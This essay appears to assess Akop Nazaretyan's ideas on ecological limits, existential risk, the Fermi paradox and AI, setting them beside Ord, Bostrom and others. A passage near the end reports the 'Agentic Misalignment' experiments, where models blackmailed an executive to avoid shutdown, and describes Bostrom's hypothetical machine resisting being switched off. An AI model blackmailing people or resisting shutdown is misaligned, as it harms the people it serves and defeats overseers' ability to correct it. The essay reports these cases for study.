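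Most of the scenarios end in what Meadows, Randers and Meadows call overshoot and collapse. *A Synopsis* describes how this happens if the world carries on as usual. As minerals and fuels become harder to extract, more capital goes into mining and drilling and less into industry. Industrial output falls, and farming and services decline with it. Around 2030 the population starts to shrink for lack of food and health care. If the model starts with twice the resources, industry grows for another 20 years, but then pollution ruins harvests. Better technology postpones the decline further, until the technology costs more than the economy can afford.

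The update put humanity about 20 percent above the level the planet could sustain. Nazaretyan replied that if humanity was already that far over the limit, and getting back would take centuries, then either humanity was doomed or the limit was not fixed. He believed the limit was not fixed.

He based this partly on the history of farming and partly on psychology. The German psychologist Karl Duncker gave people a candle, matches and a box of tacks and asked them to fix the candle to a wall. Many failed because they saw the box only as a container and didn't think to tack it to the wall as a shelf. Nazaretyan concluded from such research that people may be able to control what looks like a fixed constraint once they understand the problem more broadly. The experiment is evidence that people overlook possibilities that already exist, such as using the box as a shelf, but it doesn't establish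 that there is a way round every physical limit.

The dilemma also leaves out the possibility that people can exceed a limit for a time by using up reserves. Suppose a forest grows 100 tonnes of new wood a year and the villagers burn 120. They are 20 percent over the limit, but if the forest contains 2,000 tonnes, they can go on for a century, or less if the forest grows more slowly as it thins. The limit has not moved, but the villagers are not doomed, because they can cut their use to 80 tonnes and let the forest recover.

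Farmers on the American Great Plains have done something similar with groundwater. Meadows and colleagues report that in Kansas they were taking 12 cubic kilometres a year more from the Ogallala aquifer than flowed back in, and that 2.46 million acres had gone out of cultivation while pumping continued elsewhere. The ozone treaty shows that people can also reverse course after exceeding a limit.

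Still, Nazaretyan was right that some limits change. In 2004 *Limits* predicted that oil production would peak, probably within a decade, and said that grain production per person had been falling since 1985. Oil production has since reached new records, largely because of fracking, and the world now grows more grain per person than it did in 1985. The figure of 20 percent can change too. It came from the ecological footprint, which converts human demands into areas of land, and much of that land is hypothetical forest for absorbing carbon dioxide from fuel. Replacing coal with solar power would therefore shrink the overshoot without any new forest, although much of the carbon dioxide already in the air would stay there for centuries.

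### Did the model leave out psychology?

Nazaretyan's general complaint about forecasters only partly fits World3. The model covers several fields, and *Beyond the Limits*, the 1992 sequel, describes it as nonlinear, with feedback and delays, so it does more than extend a line. But Nazaretyan thought that even a nonlinear model could underestimate how sharply events would turn. The *Limits* books also insist that they explore possibilities and make no predictions. Elizabeth Sawin recommended the 2004 *Limits* book to readers willing to leave the optimists and pessimists to their arguments.

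He was right that World3 leaves out much of human behaviour. It contains no wars, ethnic conflict or corruption and does not distinguish rich people from poor. But according to Meadows and colleagues, these omissions probably make the model "highly optimistic", because wars would destroy capital and waste land. Adding the dangers that most worried Nazaretyan would therefore make its results more pessimistic.

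Nazaretyan also agreed with *Limits* about technology more than he suggested. *Limits* argues that a society that aims to exploit nature and ignore the future will develop tools that hasten its collapse, which is close to his own law of techno-humanitarian balance. It also argues that societies overshoot partly because people notice a limit too late, through inattention, false theories or deliberate deception.

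### Comparing the model with the world

Later data can show whether he dismissed ecological limits too soon. Resilience's *Re-reading The Limits to Growth* (2012) reports that the main projections of 1972 were impressively close to actual consumption up to 2000. This is a weak test because the model projects growth until then, and a match during the growth years cannot confirm the collapse it projects afterwards.

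Herrington (2022) describes a newer comparison she began in 2020 to see whether the world was still following the business-as-usual scenario. She explains that collapse in these scenarios means that later generations live much worse than earlier ones, not extinction. This weakens Nazaretyan's dilemma further, because a society can suffer such a decline without being doomed in his sense.

Her data fitted two scenarios best. One assumed doubled resources and ended in a collapse caused by pollution, and the other assumed very rapid technological progress and ended in a milder decline. The scenario in which society deliberately stabilizes itself fitted worst. Her result suggests that Nazaretyan was right to doubt an early shortage of raw materials, but it does not support the idea that pollution would resolve itself. However, the scenarios had only begun to diverge by 2020, so she could not tell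 from her data which one the world was following.

Evidence from outside the model is more worrying. Since 2009 a group of scientists has tried to define nine planetary boundaries, which are limits on human disturbance of systems such as the climate, fresh water and the nitrogen cycle. In September 2025 researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research reported that humanity had crossed seven, most recently ocean acidification. Crossing a boundary means leaving the range these scientists consider safe, not that collapse has begun, and some ecologists doubt that every boundary marks a real threshold for the whole planet. But the count has risen from three in 2009, partly because scientists can now measure more of the boundaries, and it is hard to be confident that limits will move when people need them to.

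### Is humanity just one species among others?

Nazaretyan also objected to what he called biocentric ecology, the view that humanity is one element of the biosphere and should live by its laws. He granted that it had made people care more about nature, but thought it had eventually led its followers to misanthropy. His figure for the Old Stone Age suggests how this could happen. If 7.5 million hunter-gatherers were already too many for wild nature, a literal return to its laws would leave room for fewer than one in a thousand of the people alive today.

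Some activists did reach that point. In 1987 a writer in the journal of the American group Earth First!, under the pen name Miss Ann Thropy, welcomed AIDS as a way to reduce the population. But biocentric ethics does not require this. Taylor (2020), in *Apocalypse Then, Now—and Future?*, describes radical environmentalists whose central belief was that all living beings have value apart from their usefulness to humans, which one can believe without valuing humans any less. Taylor, who studied these activists and sympathized with their moral views, also wants far fewer people and much lower consumption. The population could fall through smaller families rather than an epidemic.

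Nazaretyan proposed replacing biocentric ecology with the idea of the anthroposphere, a combined system of nature and culture that began to form with farming about 10,000 years ago. In this system, plants, animals and microbes are the supporting structure and the human mind is the control unit. What people think and value therefore matters increasingly for the survival of both nature and society.

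This claim is about who has power over nature, whereas biocentric ethics is about what has value, so both could be true. It also overstates human control. In 1991 eight people moved into Biosphere 2, a sealed and very expensive complex of gardens and miniature ecosystems in Arizona. Microbes in the rich soil used up oxygen faster than the plants replaced it, and after 16 months the level had fallen from about 21 to 14 percent. The managers had designed the entire system, but they still had to pump in oxygen to keep the air breathable.

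### His own extrapolation

Nazaretyan extrapolated too, since he got his mid-century turning point by extending a curve. He could reply that the curve covers 4 billion years and draws on many fields, and that he used it to show that a trend must end. But *Limits* also followed growth to the point where it could not continue, so he could not fault it for doing the same.

Nazaretyan wrote that a forecast is only as good as the match between the trend and the scale of the question. By that standard, a trend over billions of years is a poor guide to events within a few decades. The curve is also based only on dates and leaves out psychology. He was impressed that the transitions had stayed on schedule despite meteorites, volcanic eruptions and human "free will", but it is odd that this convinced him if the mind has a growing influence on events. Perhaps the curve determines only when the crisis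 comes and people decide how it ends, but the dates of past transitions cannot show that.

He offered his forecast about harmful mutations as further support for the mid-century date. The forecast extends a trend within a single field, as Malthus did with food.

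## How do his views compare with Western thinking on existential risk?

Nazaretyan and the best-known Western writers on existential risk agree that humanity's power has grown faster than its wisdom. They disagree about the remedy, and Nazaretyan was much less afraid of AI than most of the Western writers are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk in 2002 as a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

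The closest match is Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher at Oxford. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord argued that humanity entered a time of extreme danger on 16 July 1945, when the United States tested the first atomic bomb. From then on, he argued, people had the power to destroy their whole future, and their wisdom lagged far behind that power. This is close to Nazaretyan's law of techno-humanitarian balance, but Nazaretyan thought the imbalance began with the first stone tools. Ord therefore sees the situation as new, with little guidance available from the past, whereas Nazaretyan saw it as the largest case of an old problem that some societies had already solved.

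Ord also estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. He put the risk from AI that does not share human values at 1 in 10, from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 and from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000. These are personal judgements, but they show what he fears most. Nazaretyan once gave civilization even odds of survival, as Martin Rees did, but neither broke the estimate down by danger. A collapse from which people later recovered would count as a failure of civilization to survive in Rees's estimate, but not as an existential catastrophe in Ord's.

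The resemblance probably doesn't come from borrowing. Nazaretyan published his idea in Russian in 1991 and wrote an English article called "Power and Wisdom" in 2003, but Ord credited the contrast to the American astronomer Carl Sagan, who drew it in 1994. Nazaretyan wrote in 2013 that books in Russian could hardly have influenced foreign authors. He had been surprised to see Western physicists beginning to give mind a role in the cosmos, as some Russians had done for decades.

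There is more evidence that Western thinkers influenced Nazaretyan than that he influenced them, though it is patchy. He took ideas from Rees and Bill Joy, but his 2017 article cites nothing by Bostrom, who had been writing about existential risk for fifteen years. He knew some of the Western debate about AI, because in 2014 he reviewed *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection of essays on it, for the journal *Minds and Machines*. The review lists two references, one to Ray Kurzweil and one to Nazaretyan's own book. Both traditions may owe something to *Intelligent Life in the Universe* (1966), in which Sagan and the Soviet astrophysicist Iosif Shklovsky asked how long a technical civilization lasts before it destroys itself.

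### Changing people or watching them

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white or grey, meaning helpful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His main example was an imaginary world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, which only states have produced so far, but nobody could have known how hard a bomb would be to make before physicists worked it out.

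Nazaretyan thought humanity had survived nuclear weapons because it had adjusted to them psychologically and made treaties. That may help explain why governments have not used the bomb since 1945, but not why terrorists don't have one, which has more to do with the difficulty of enriching uranium. If enrichment had been easier, humanity would have had almost no time to adjust.

Bostrom believed a world with a black ball could survive only by leaving the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing mass murder, no authority can reliably stop states from harming one another, and people have widely varying motives. He put most of his hope in preventive policing and global governance. In the extreme version of this policing, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI alerts an officer when someone seems to be building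 a weapon. Bostrom did not recommend building this now, and he recognized that it could lead to permanent tyranny.

Nazaretyan also wanted a more united world, but he hoped to achieve it by changing what people value. In 2018 he appealed to what he called the law of hierarchical compensations, which holds that a complex system can become more varied as a whole only if its lower levels become more uniform. For example, once drivers all give up the choice of which side of the road to use, they can travel anywhere. He inferred that if nations and religions faded and people accepted common norms, individuals and small groups could become more different from one another. Bostrom, by contrast, would leave nations and religions alone and limit what people can do unobserved.

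Bostrom's case is stronger when weapons are cheap. Suppose one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy. That is 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion, and if moral education dissuaded 99 percent of them, 80 would remain. Nazaretyan measured cultural regulation partly by the thinking of the average member of society, but with such weapons the few worst people matter more than the average person. His approach suits weapons that need the cooperation of thousands of people, many of whom could refuse.

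Even states need to be monitored. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which has no inspections, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Nazaretyan praised Cold War agreements as signs of a new solidarity, but this one failed because the Soviet Union could cheat with little fear of discovery.

The Belgrade astronomer Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, doubts that policing is enough. He objects to Bostrom's claim that humanity has avoided a black ball because "we have just been lucky", since luck is hard to prove and inventors do not draw at random. New technologies grow out of older ones, so he thinks researchers could map which lines of work lead to danger. He mentions that H. G. Wells's 1914 novel describing nuclear war inspired the physicist Leo Szilard before Szilard thought of the nuclear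 chain reaction in 1933. This example also shows the limits of mapping, because people built the bomb even though it had been foreseen.

Ćirković also comes closer to Nazaretyan by asking why anyone would want to destroy civilization. He names his answer after Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarian rule creates many such people, so heavy surveillance could produce the enemies it is meant to catch. This is a reasonable worry, but his main evidence is a fictional character, and totalitarian rule doesn't explain Aum Shinrikyo, whose members grew up in a democracy.

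### Could machines turn on their makers?

Nazaretyan thought a war between humans and "cyborgs" made good cinema but was implausible. In his 2013 article, he argued that such stories depend on two false contrasts.

Nazaretyan questioned the contrast between artificial and natural intelligence. He believed the mind of a modern adult is already artificial, since culture shapes even simple sensations and words can change how they feel. A sugar pill, for example, can ease pain in someone who believes it is medicine. Only the body and a few basic needs remain natural, and culture has altered even those needs. He therefore thought that moving intelligence partly into machines would continue an old process, and he saw no reason for it to end in war.

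The other contrast concerns how intelligence relates to morality. Nazaretyan followed Socrates and Confucius in thinking that the two belong together, and supported this with his theory of selection, in which societies that were clever but unrestrained had died out. The surviving intelligence had developed along with restraint, and he thought it kept a memory of the disasters that had shaped it. He did not expect it to lose that memory in a new physical form, but if it did, its power would soon make it unable to survive.

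Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. His well-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips. It could be brilliant at engineering and persuasion and use both only for that goal. Without hating anyone, it might take resources that people need and resist being switched off, because both would help it make more paper clips. Nazaretyan's argument was about hostility, so it does not cover a machine that is merely indifferent.

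Bostrom's claim about which minds could exist is compatible with Nazaretyan's claim about which minds last. But selection works only after the damage is done. In Nazaretyan's own story of the Mountain Khmer, the hunters killed off the game before their society collapsed. An AI that was bound to ruin itself could ruin its makers first. Neighbouring societies usually survived the collapse of an ancient society, but a global catastrophe might leave no survivors.

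It is also doubtful that we can learn much about a newly trained system from selection among societies. Nazaretyan was right that AI would be a product of culture, perhaps more so than he expected, since today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. But that writing describes fraud and conquest as well as restraint, and a model can learn about restraint without becoming restrained. Societies were selected over centuries by whether they survived, whereas developers adjust a model within months, largely according to how well it performs tasks and how people or other models rate its answers. A model that only appears restrained can get the same ratings as one that is.

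Experiments have shown that AI models can identify an act as wrong and still do it. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave 16 models from several companies control of email accounts at fictional firms. In one test, the emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96 percent of the trials, and some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was wrong before going ahead. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, so the result is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. But it is hard to reconcile with the Socratic view that anyone who knows what is right will do it.

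An AI model can do this kind of harm without being at war with anyone. Under Nazaretyan's law, great power with too little restraint is dangerous, so his general theory is a better guide to this risk than his remarks about AI.

Nazaretyan himself later became less confident. In 2017 he suspected that even a part-human, part-machine intelligence might need the image of an enemy. If machines inherit the human past, they could inherit this need too, and humans would be an obvious choice of enemy.

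### Merging with machines

Nazaretyan expected the history of "biological" humanity to end this century, either in disaster or in a merger with machines. He thought a merger could solve the problem of harmful mutations. It might also free the mind from the brain circuits that he blamed for people's need for conflict.

This makes it hard to accept the contrast that Alieksieieva and Bogachevska (2020), in *The Techno-Humanitarian Balance and Modernity*, draw between Nazaretyan and the transhumanists, who want to use technology to change human nature. They say that Bostrom and his fellow transhumanist David Pearce regard technology as part of human nature, while Nazaretyan thought humans and technology had different origins. On the view they attribute to Nazaretyan, people live in a foreign environment and need restraints to adapt to it. They compared a model based on each view and concluded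 that Bostrom's was the effective one.

Restraint was central for Nazaretyan, but he thought the earliest humans could not have survived without tools, and that culture had made the human mind what it is. He also wrote that people had resolved every major crisis in their relations with nature by making society and its surroundings more artificial, never by going back. His 2013 book *Nonlinear Future* carried the imprint of Russia 2045, a movement that the businessman Dmitry Itskov founded to transfer human minds into artificial bodies. Nazaretyan's article of the same year shows that he shared much of the movement's hope, though the imprint does not prove that he shared its timetable.

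Alieksieieva and Bogachevska also make Bostrom sound too relaxed about technology. He has spent much of his career warning about inventions that could end civilization. Nazaretyan was more optimistic about AI than Bostrom.

### Why is the sky silent?

Nazaretyan applied his idea of selection to other planets too. He believed creative intelligence could eventually control matter and energy on any scale. If so, the universe should be full of visible engineering, yet astronomers have found none. The physicist Enrico Fermi raised this puzzle in about 1950 by asking where everybody was. In his 1991 book, Nazaretyan proposed a "universal natural selection" of planetary civilizations, in which those whose self-control keeps up with their power reach a cosmic stage and the others destroy themselves. He thought very few would succeed, perhaps only one.

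The American economist Robin Hanson developed a similar idea in 1996 and called it the Great Filter. He listed nine steps from a suitable star system to a civilization that spreads through space, including the first reproducing molecules, complex cells and animals that use tools. Since nobody seems to have completed the last step, at least one step must be extremely unlikely. The important question is whether humanity has already passed that step.

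If our galaxy has a billion suitable planets and no civilization has spread from any of them, the chance of getting through every step from lifeless planet to spreading civilization is probably below one in a billion. If life begins on only one suitable planet in a million, the later steps need to stop only a thousand planets, but if it begins on all of them, the later steps must stop all billion. Finding simple life on Mars that had started independently would therefore be bad news, because it would make it more likely that the hardest step is still ahead of us.

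Nazaretyan did not notice that this reasoning affected his own theory. In 2017 he favoured the hypothesis that life began once in the Galaxy and that meteorites carried it to every suitable planet within about 215 million years. If so, something after the origin of life must have held the other planets back. It could have been the step to complex cells, which took well over a billion years on Earth, or the self-destruction that Nazaretyan feared. He thought planets had failed at every stage but never estimated where most of them stopped.

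Self-destruction explains why we see no signs of other civilizations only if almost all of them destroy themselves, since a single survivor could spread across the Galaxy. Nazaretyan suggested that minds might carry a kind of "natural self-destruction program", because the brain periodically seeks out fear and hatred. But he based this on the human brain, and a species on another planet might have evolved very differently. Hostile AI would also be a poor explanation, since the machines could spread through space after destroying their makers.

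We may see no sign of other civilizations because there are none. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord took into account how little scientists know about each step toward a detectable civilization, especially the origin of life. They found a substantial chance that humans are alone in the observable universe. The silence is therefore weak evidence that civilizations destroy themselves.

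### What does past survival prove?

Nazaretyan knew that observers can exist only on a planet where evolution has not failed, but he attributed humanity's survival to a protective mechanism. He argued that humanity as a whole had so far controlled its tools because cultural restraint had grown with them.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom explained the problem with this kind of inference in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). People cannot find a catastrophe in their past that would have prevented them from existing, so the record makes such catastrophes look rarer than they are. If P is the chance of a catastrophe and Q is the chance that observers exist after one, the share of observers who will find a catastrophe in their past is:

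PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If half of 1,000 planets suffer a catastrophe that only one planet in ten survives, there will be observers on the 500 planets that escaped it and on 50 of the others. Only 50 of those 550 planets, or 9 percent, will have a catastrophe in their record, although the true rate was 50 percent. Similarly, if species each had an even chance of surviving each of Nazaretyan's seven turning points, one in 128 would survive them all without any protective mechanism, and its historians might still see a law in its history.

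Teruji Thomas argued in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that this effect is largely an illusion. One reason to doubt the effect is that the calculation assumes a known level of danger. People who do not know whether their world is safe can treat their own existence as some evidence that it is, because observers are more likely to arise in a safe world.

The anthropic shadow also affects only part of Nazaretyan's evidence. When a single society collapses, people elsewhere survive to record it, so historians can compare failed societies with surviving ones. The same is partly true of nuclear war. If a war had a 50 percent chance of happening and observers had a 90 percent chance of surviving it, 47 percent of observers would find one in their past, which is close to the true rate. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is therefore evidence that restraint, luck or both have prevented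 one, though it doesn't show how much was luck.

### What would be lost?

Many Western writers argue that existential risk matters because of how many people might live in the future. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) cite one low estimate that 10 quadrillion people could live in the future even if humanity never leaves Earth. On that figure, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would save an expected 10 billion lives, more than the number of people alive today. This reasoning underlies strong longtermism, the view that the best choices are often those with the best effects on the far future.

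Nazaretyan made no such calculations. He cared about whether intelligence would come to shape the universe, and he thought this prospect could give people a meaning in life that did not depend on having an enemy. He also believed that if humanity failed, another civilization might take over its cosmic role, so the failure would be a disaster for humans but not for the universe. Ord is closer to him here than the calculations suggest, because one of several reasons Ord gives for protecting humanity is that it may be the only part of the universe able to understand the whole.

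Cremer and Kemp criticize the dominant Western approach for combining longtermism with two other uncommon beliefs, transhumanism and total utilitarianism (which aims for the largest possible sum of well-being). They point out that, on Bostrom's definition, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, just like extinction in a nuclear war. They suspect most people would disagree. They also think it is undemocratic for a small and wealthy group to decide which futures are worth protecting, although they accept that an unpopular view may be correct.

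Like Bostrom, Nazaretyan regarded a long standstill as a failure, but for a different reason. He expected it to end in decay, a prediction that could turn out to be false. Bostrom considers permanent stagnation a catastrophe even if everyone lives comfortably, because humanity would never achieve most of what it could.

The complaint about democracy applies to Nazaretyan at least as strongly. He wanted an international education programme to loosen people's attachment to nations and religions, but he had no plan for asking them whether they wanted this. About three quarters of the world's people identify with a religion, and he hoped to teach them to find solidarity and meaning without "appeals to a Heavenly Lord".
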